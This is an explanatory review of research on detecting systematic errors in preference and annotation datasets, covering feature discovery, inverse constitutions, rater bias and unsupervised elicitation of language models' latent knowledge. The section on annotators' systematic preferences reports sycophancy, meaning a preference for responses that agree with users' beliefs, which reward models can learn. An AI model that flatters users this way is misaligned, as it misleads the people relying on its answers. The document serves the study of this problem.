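UltraFeedback had a real error on this scale. According to Wu, a scoring bug made its ratings favour the wrong response in nearly half of all examples. People found the error by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

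## Can they reveal annotators' systematic preferences?

Besides flagging individual labels, researchers have looked for patterns in annotators' choices across whole datasets, because a bias such as a preference for long answers becomes visible only when thousands of labels favour them. A single label in favour of a long answer is no evidence of bias, since the longer answer may well be better.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described each pair of responses in the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH by 23 features chosen in advance, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from those features. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently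 among the most predictive features. This method can reveal a preference only if the researchers include a feature for it.

### Learning the features from the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, present a method that finds the features itself, in three steps.

The first step turns the two responses in a pair into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each and subtracts one from the other. The difference records how response A differs from response B, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder makes them easier to interpret. It compresses and reconstructs its input like any autoencoder, but it may use only a few of its internal features each time. Here it has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair:

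$$e_A - e_B \approx D z$$

The list $z$ holds the 32 feature values, most of them zero, and the matrix $D$ turns them back into an embedding difference. Because only a few features can be nonzero for each pair, each one tends to capture a single recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's sign shows which response has more of that trait. For example, a feature for refusing the request is positive when only A refuses, negative when only B does, and zero when neither does.

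The second step puts the features into words. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It repeats this with different pairs until there are five descriptions. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the program keeps the description whose results correlate best with the feature's values.

Only the third step uses the preference labels. For each feature $j$, a logistic regression estimates how the feature affects the choice:

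$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the difference in word count, included so that $\beta_j$ doesn't reflect a preference for longer responses. If $\beta_j$ is −0.37, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that annotators chose A by $e^{-0.37}$, or about 0.69. The method is unsupervised in the sense used here because it needs no trusted labels and the language models describe differences between responses without judging which is better.

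Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: Anthropic-HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, LMArena (votes by users of a chatbot comparison website, formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment and PRISM (conversations about values), Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and the preference data mixture for the language model Tulu 3. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a preference for confident falsehoods.

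To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture, the researchers compared them with a reward model trained on the same labels. The last column gives the features' improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's.

| Dataset | AUC, reward model | AUC, 32 features | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
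| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Anthropic-HH | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67 per cent, which is impressive for 32 features, but the result is poor on Anthropic-HH, the dataset on which Sharma and colleagues' regression nearly matched a reward model. One likely reason is that the features come from the responses alone, while whether an answer agrees with the user also depends on what the user said. When Movva and colleagues gave a classifier information about how prompt and response relate, its AUC on Anthropic-HH rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only a small part of the gap.

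### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps don't use the labels, so they can show which preferences a dataset can measure before anyone pays for annotation. Movva and colleagues distinguish these measurable preferences from the expressed preferences that annotators reveal by choosing. If the two responses in every pair are equally religious, annotators can't show whether they prefer religious or secular responses.

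Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt after being asked for diverse values. Those responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM can therefore be used to measure whether people want a chatbot to discuss abortion, but it is less suited to measuring which values they want the answer to reflect.

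A missing comparison is the preference-data counterpart of an omission, and it is equally hard to find from the data alone. The autoencoder lists only the ways in which responses do differ, so somebody has to compare its list with the purpose of the dataset to find what is missing. If a dataset is meant to cover religious values and nothing on the list concerns religion, it needs different responses rather than more annotators.

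### Votes against refusals

On LMArena, the strongest preference was against refusals. Holding length constant, a response that refused had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower than one whose rival refused. Movva and colleagues read pairs with high values of the refusal feature and found that the refusals were typically correct responses to toxic requests, while the other response often contained unsafe content. Users also voted against responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and did so even in pairs without a refusal.

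To find out whether these votes affect training, the researchers flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer on 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A model trained with 1,000 labels flipped chose it on 46.2 per cent. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

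Flipping labels worked much better here than in Yeh and Li's PrefCleanBench, where removing suspect pairs was usually more effective. Their detectors flagged any label that looked doubtful, including many for pairs where neither response was clearly better. Here the method located pairs that fit one specific pattern, but a person had read examples of that pattern and decided which response should be preferred. That decision came from outside the data, and the safety test depends on a similar judgement.

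The same votes also rank chatbots. After flipping the 1,000 labels, Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings of 30 models, and 16 ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Writing preferences as principles

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this and search for the constitution that best reproduces existing labels. In symbols, they look for

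$$\arg\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

where $p_o$ are the original labels, $p_M(c)$ are the labels that a language model $M$ gives when it follows the constitution $c$, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. Their algorithm approximates this in five steps:

1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
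2. K-means clustering groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each cluster.
4. The language model applies each principle to the pairs, voting for the first response, the second, or "not relevant". The program compares these votes with the labels.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the best, usually five.

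Steps 4 and 5 contribute most to the method's accuracy. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random choice of principles, accuracy on one set of artificial labels fell from 87 to 52 per cent.

The next table shows how often a language model reproduced the labels with and without a constitution. The reversed datasets have every label swapped. Each PRISM row covers annotators born in a different region.

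| Labels | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial: arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Artificial: truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval (human labels) | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 27% | 66% |
| PRISM, group A | 58% | 77% |
| PRISM, group B | 57% | 61% |

Only the AlpacaEval figures come from pairs that the algorithm had not seen, and all these experiments are small, using between 30 and 80 pairs to build each constitution. The reversed labels are the most informative, because a language model's own judgements already match most of the preferences in AlpacaEval, so it can reproduce the ordinary labels without learning anything from the constitution. To reproduce reversed labels, it needs principles that describe the data and contradict those judgements. The weaker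 GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced only 39 per cent of the reversed labels when it used the constitutions that GPT-4o had written for them, so a low score can also result from a model's failure to apply the principles rather than from a fault in the principles.

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, selected the ones that looked problematic by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. Each cell gives the share of relevant pairs in which the principle predicted the label, followed in brackets by the share of all pairs that were relevant.

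| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| takes a firm position and ignores the nuances | 58.6% (10.8%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
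| stays vague and too general to be useful | 30.4% (15.7%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |

The length row shows why it helps to look at the whole dataset. A principle that agrees with the labels 57 per cent of the time is little help in predicting any particular label. But the Chatbot Arena figure covers nearly 5,000 pairs, and if length made no difference, the share would rarely exceed 52 per cent. The figure for numbered lists on AlpacaEval is higher but is based on only about 79 pairs.

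Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be more general and missed the LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for formatted text. However, Findeis and colleagues found the preference for numbered lists on Chatbot Arena when they generated 400 principles, so keeping only ten probably explains part of the difference. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight principles and only four features remained significant when both sets were in the same regression.

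### Are the descriptions accurate and stable?

A feature can predict labels well and still have a misleading description. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in each dataset passed Movva and colleagues' test for an accurate description. Simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings did worse. An average of 12.7 features passed when they were the individual embedding dimensions that varied most, and 4.9 passed when they were principal components.

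The test is lenient, though. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 between the description and the feature is enough to pass. The average correlation across all features was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in its feature. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the model that applies the description can only answer "A", "B" or "neither", while the feature also varies in strength. Even so, a reader who takes "refuses user's request" as a full account of what the feature measures will sometimes be wrong. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

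Annotators' own explanations are a more independent check. Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote why they preferred a response. A language model judged that 60 per cent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair of responses. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, 33 per cent still matched, so many of the feature descriptions or explanations must be quite general.

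There is less evidence on stability. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of Anthropic-HH with another random seed and with another embedding model, and matched each feature to the most similar one from the new run. They call the results very similar but show only five matches for each comparison. One match pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with a feature about brief answers that lack detail, two findings that a safety team would treat very differently.

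Constitutions also vary from run to run. A principle favouring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of six runs on the ordinary AlpacaEval labels. On the reversed labels, accuracy ranged from 54 to 72 per cent between runs. Findeis and colleagues note that quite different constitutions can explain the same labels equally well, and that a principle that predicts the labels may not be the annotators' reason for choosing them. They also warn against concluding that a dataset is free of harmful biases just because the algorithm found none.

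### Preferences that change with the annotator's state

All of these methods estimate an average over the whole dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators' preferences may change while they work. An annotator who has spent weeks reading about violence and self-harm might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that suggest a next step.

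If a share $f$ of the labels comes from annotators in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the average probability becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the labels are affected and the shift toward the comforting answer is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher than it otherwise would. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it may not make the estimate much more precise, because annotators who share an employer and a workload may make similar errors. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

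These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis on real annotators. Their evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from preference labelling. The most direct of their five predictions is that the preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of what each annotator read and when, which companies rarely publish. The other four concern the behaviour of trained models.

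Their planned pilot study doesn't involve annotators either. It would give three versions of Tulu 3, from successive stages of training, 200 prompts on subjects from grief to plain factual questions, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers offer comfort. This would check whether the measurements are reliable. As the two researchers say, a positive result would not show that annotators' state was the cause.

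The framework has a practical use for anyone who collects preference data. A regression on the full dataset mixes changes in annotators' preferences during a work shift with their ordinary preferences. A regression on the first and last hour of each work shift could separate the two, but only if the dataset records times and annotator identities.

### When is a pattern an error?

Finding a pattern does not settle whether to remove it. Much of the variation in preference labels reflects reasonable differences between people, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which they had only slight preferences. The researchers read 100 such pairs from each dataset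 and drew up a list of ten causes. These are the most common ones (a pair can have several):

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
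| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Of the causes of disagreement, mistakes in a response are the most likely to lead to annotation errors, because some annotators may not notice them. Such mistakes played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements. The categories leave room for judgement, and when three of the researchers classified new pairs independently, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

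Reward models' scores barely reflect this kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 labels. It scored its preferred response 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed and 1.34 points above when they were sharply divided. The reward gap therefore doesn't show whether a label reflects a minority's preference or a mistake.

One position is that developers should remove a pattern in the labels, such as a preference for long answers, if they would not want a model to learn it. A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, and a language model trained to score well may then exaggerate the pattern. Findeis and colleagues argue that an undesirable principle that fits the labels is a concern even if no annotator followed it deliberately.

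The opposing view is that annotators were asked for their preferences and gave them, so "correcting" the labels replaces their values with the developer's. The strongest evidence for this is that preferences differ between people and between datasets. On Community Alignment, annotators overall strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena and hurt it on Anthropic-HH, which is more plausibly a difference in humour than a mistake by either group.

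The labels are compatible with both positions, for the same reason that they could not show whether the sarcastic comments were mislabelled. Whether a vote is an error depends on the task. LMArena asks users which response they prefer, so a user who votes against a refusal has answered correctly. The vote becomes an error when a developer uses it to train a model that should refuse dangerous requests, because the question is then which response the model should give. For a choice between a list and a paragraph, there may be no correct answer to either question, and fitting the model to each user makes more sense than relabelling.

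A pattern that sounds like bias may consist largely of correct labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined sycophancy in Chatbot Arena, Anthropic-HH and Community Alignment, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This narrows the 2023 finding. Flipping every label that favours agreement would turn many correct labels into errors.

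Conversely, every label may be defensible and a model may still learn the wrong lesson from the pattern. Community Alignment annotators disfavoured responses that emphasised environmental sustainability, by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of these annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Choosing the other response was reasonable each time, but a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when the user asks about it. The labels don't need correcting, but the dataset needs more pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

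## Can another model expose errors that all annotators share?

Nothing in the 10,000 comments or their labels shows whether sarcastic insults count as abuse. A language model trained on other text may have learned this from the many conversations in which people took sarcasm as an insult. Researchers can have the model label the items again and inspect the disagreements, as with the committees of outside reward models. Or they can search the model's answers or internal activations for a coherent set of labels, without using the annotators' labels.

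### Relabelling and comparing

In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried relabelling C-STS, a dataset of sentence pairs. The original annotators had rated from 1 to 5 how similar the two sentences were in one respect, called the condition, such as the number of people or the color of an animal. Four researchers and graduate students relabelled the 2,834 pairs in the validation set, dropped 214 whose condition made no sense, and chose a different label for 55 per cent.

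Many of these differences come from new rules rather than careless annotators. Two numbers are either equal or not, so the relabellers allowed only 1, 3 and 5 for conditions that compare numbers. This made every original label of 2 or 4 on such a pair wrong.

Asking a language model for the similarity score worked badly with GPT-3.5. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the new labels. Tu and colleagues got much better results by asking it easier questions and calculating the label from the answers:

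1. GPT-3.5 answers a question about each sentence, such as "What is the number of people?", in a word or phrase.
2. K-means groups similar pairs of answers, so that answers about numbers are mostly in one cluster and answers about colors in another.
3. Within each cluster, the program ranks the pairs by how close the embeddings of their two answers are and converts the ranks to labels. If a fifth of the labels should be 1, the least similar fifth of the pairs get a 1.
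4. The program flags every pair whose new label differs from the original.

Clustering makes the ranking fairer, because the distance between "two" and "three" isn't comparable to the distance between "red" and "blue". The table shows F1 with and without it, for three ways of deciding how many pairs get each label:

| Share of pairs given each label | F1 without clustering | F1 with clustering |
|---|---|---|
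| Equal shares | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| As in the original labels | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| As in the corrected labels | 79.4 | 82.4 |

These scores look high mainly because errors are so common. Flagging every pair would give an F1 of 71. The best result also relies on trusted labels for the shares and for the number of clusters, which Tu and colleagues chose to maximise F1. Without those labels, the score is 75.4, about 4 points above flagging every pair.

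The last two rows also show how a shared error can get into the check. The original annotators used the middle of the scale more often than the relabellers did. A program that matches the original annotators' proportion of each label also reproduces this pattern, even though its answers come from another model.

Some errors remained because the model or the embedding was wrong. GPT-3.5 answered "Two small pieces of cake" when asked about the number of plates. In another pair, the answers were "No meat" and "Meat included", which have opposite meanings but similar embeddings.

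### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain the right answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for the answer in the activations. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

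Each item becomes a yes-no question, such as "Is this comment abusive?", and the model reads it once with "Yes" as the answer ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). The program subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, so that the final word itself no longer separates them. It then trains a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true, by minimising

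$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own it would be satisfied by a probe that always answers 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which is 0.85 in the first case.

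Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not affect most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS stayed at about 83 per cent on UnifiedQA, so the model's activations still contained the right answers.

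The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a consistent probe has the same loss when the ends are swapped. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the better direction. An annotation team could choose the direction that agrees with most of its labels, but this again assumes that most of them are correct.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" measured how often CCS's answers were right, not how well CCS finds annotation errors. At 71 per cent accuracy, it would be a poor detector. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, about nine in ten of its disagreements with the labels would be false alarms.

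### Internal coherence maximisation

Negation is a weak constraint, because it connects only two versions of the same question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that also make sense together. In internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a set of labels $D$ gets the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

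The sum, called mutual predictability, is high if a pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ after reading all the other items with their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I(D)$.

One example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that favours honesty and correct code is the most predictable to the model, because the two belong together under its concept of "harmless".

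With a thousand items there are far too many possible sets to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight random items random labels.
2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model considers most probable given the rest.
3. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for the two items and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls by $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and slowly drops.
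5. Repeat from step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 with a probability of 90 per cent at the first step and about 46 per cent at the thousandth. On average, it needed two to four steps per item.

Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted Llama models with labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on test items:

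| Task | Trusted labels | One human label per item | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

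The test on blog posts is the best evidence that a model can do better than its annotators. Five people who tried the task were right only 60 per cent of the time. The correct answers came from the bloggers' reports about themselves, so the test didn't depend on the annotators' judgement.

The Alpaca result can't show the same thing, because its reference labels are majority votes of four people. If ICM had corrected an error that people generally share, the test would have counted the correction as a mistake. The 68.0 per cent result shows that ICM predicts the majority's opinion better than a model trained on individual opinions.

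### ICM and reward models

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 preference pairs with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's high-quality human labels for the same pairs. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the ICM-trained model was right 79 per cent of the time but did worse on average than the human-supervised one. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM-trained model did slightly better than the human-supervised one. The ICM-trained models also did better than reward models trained on only 512 human labels, by 6 per cent for Sonnet and 15.2 per cent for Haiku.

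Each of the two Sonnet reward models was then used to train a chat assistant. A third Anthropic reward model gave the two assistants about the same average score, with the ICM assistant higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. If this third model shares preferences with the other two, the comparison would not reveal an error common to all three.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), whose team included one of the ICM paper's authors, later had trouble repeating its smaller experiments. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, they ran the published code with the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the program had finished labelling 256 items. Without trusted labels to measure accuracy, a user would not know when to stop the program.

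They also found that much simpler methods come close to ICM's reported results. In one of them, bootstrapping, the model labels some items in each round, and these become examples in the prompt for the next. On Alpaca, even one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled examples. These datasets are therefore an easy test, on which the pretrained model mostly needs to recognise the task. Part of the TruthfulQA result may also be an artefact, because the consistency rule in that experiment used information about which answers share the same correct label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal the labels of several others.

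### Consistent answers that aren't true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that truth isn't the only thing that behaves consistently. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$ has a CCS loss of

$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

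because $h$ is either 0 or 1. This is the lowest possible loss, so the loss alone gives no reason to prefer truth to bananas. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe can represent it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and trained probes on a model with 70 billion parameters. When they ended half of the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the CCS probes predicted the final word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

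In a third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and gave wrong answers only when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the text to be sorted. Nearly half of the CCS probes still reproduced her error on companies while doing well on other topics. This resembles an annotator's systematic error, and a probe that does well on other topics would look reliable. Simpler methods, such as k-means on the same activations, mostly got the companies right.

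One reply is that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so a person could pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text on the internet requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. One of these features could easily represent what a typical annotator believes.

Another reply is to remove the distractions. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) cluster the activations and then subtract each cluster's average. If the banana prompts form one cluster and the shed prompts another, this removes the difference between them.

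Wen and colleagues answer that mutual predictability is a stronger requirement than negation. It rules out arbitrary features, but it still selects whatever concept is most salient to the model. They show this with a task that always labels the poem mentioning the sun as the better of two. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. An unusual definition of abuse in an annotation guideline would cause the same problem.

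*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to all its answers. It proves that optimising coherence works when the model's prior is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. This fits the two-worlds argument, since the pretrained model supplies the information that the labels lack. If the model has the wrong definition of abuse, a coherent set of answers will be wrong too.

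### Tests with misleading features

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested how serious the problem is on more realistic data. It used CCS, several other probes, and bootstrapping, which replaced ICM because ICM was too expensive to run.

They first took solutions to maths problems and added features unrelated to correctness. When a character agreed with one of the solutions, this lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

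The next test used political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a claim was correct, almost every method's answers matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this. If annotators had judged the claims by which political side made them, most of these methods would have tended to confirm the annotators' errors.

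CCS did clearly worse at judging solutions when all the training examples were correct than when half were. A team checking labels with CCS would create a similar imbalance if it turned each label into a claim, such as "the label 'harmless' is right for this comment", because most labels in an ordinary dataset are right. Asking whether the comment itself is harmless avoids this problem if the dataset has similar numbers of harmless and harmful comments.

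The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic. They could therefore confidently contradict labels on preference pairs where neither response is clearly better and there is no error to find.

Canavan and colleagues tried some remedies, including combining many probes and adding training on easy questions with known answers. These helped in some cases but not reliably. They also ran cluster normalisation on part of the data and say that it didn't change their conclusions. Their main worry is that a failure would go unnoticed, since people use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

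### Models trained on systematic errors

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) examines whether a model that learns from systematically wrong labels loses the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately trained models to make systematic errors. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob's rule for addition counts a sum as right if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 is labeled true and 23 + 45 = 68 is labeled false. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 datasets and eight base models.

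Mallen and colleagues mainly tested probes on Bob's hard questions, where the model's own answers are wrong. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's errors and Alice's correct answers a probe could close. The gap runs from an AUC of 0.53 to 0.87.

| Probe | Training data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
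| Main direction of variation (PCA) | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | all questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | all questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The 75 per cent is encouraging because it means that the middle layers of these models still represented the right answer while the output followed Bob's rule, and that a probe could find that answer without being trained on any of Bob's questions.

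The fourth row is closer to the situation of someone with a faulty dataset, who doesn't know which questions to trust. In that row, CCS closed only 15 per cent of the gap, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. It did much better on Alice's easy questions, but choosing those required knowing that their answers were right.

The experiment was also favourable because every model saw correct labels under Alice's name. Training therefore encouraged it to keep the right answer, and the name signalled when to use the wrong one. If all annotators share an error, the data has no correct labels like Alice's to play this role. Knowledge from pretraining may still survive, but these results don't establish that.

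Weak-to-strong generalisation, which is motivated by the same concern, trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will learn the intended task and not the supervisor's mistakes. But like any classifier trained on noisy labels, the strong model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. Wen and colleagues describe ICM as a special case that ignores the weak supervisor. On the blog posts, this worked better than prompting the model with the annotators' labels, of which only 53.8 per cent were right. However, labels that are almost half wrong are an extreme case, and in most datasets the annotators' labels are too informative to discard.

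### Do the models make different mistakes?

Both routes depend on the checking model not making the annotators' mistakes. Its overall accuracy is weak evidence of this. Suppose annotators labelled 100 sarcastic insults "harmless" and got the other 9,900 comments right. Two models that check the labels are each wrong about 5 per cent of the ordinary comments. One is also wrong about 5 per cent of the sarcastic insults, while the other repeats the annotators' mistake on 90 of the 100.

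| | Understands sarcasm | Shares the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| Annotation errors found | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 2% |

The models differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but one finds almost all of the errors and the other almost none. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a method for reading a model's knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as its errors are not correlated with theirs.

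A second checking model helps only if its errors are independent of the first model's. On a task with two answers, independent models with accuracies $a$ and $b$ should agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the items. For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, this is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, they must both be wrong on 12 per cent of the items, instead of the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. In that case, 60 per cent of each model's mistakes are shared with the other, and one in seven of the answers they agree on is wrong.

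Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison for CCS and PCA, which use the same activations but have very different aims. In every case tested, the two agreed more often than independent methods would. Some of the excess agreement could come from questions that are hard for any method, as with human annotators. Even so, trying a second method on the same model is a weaker check than it appears.

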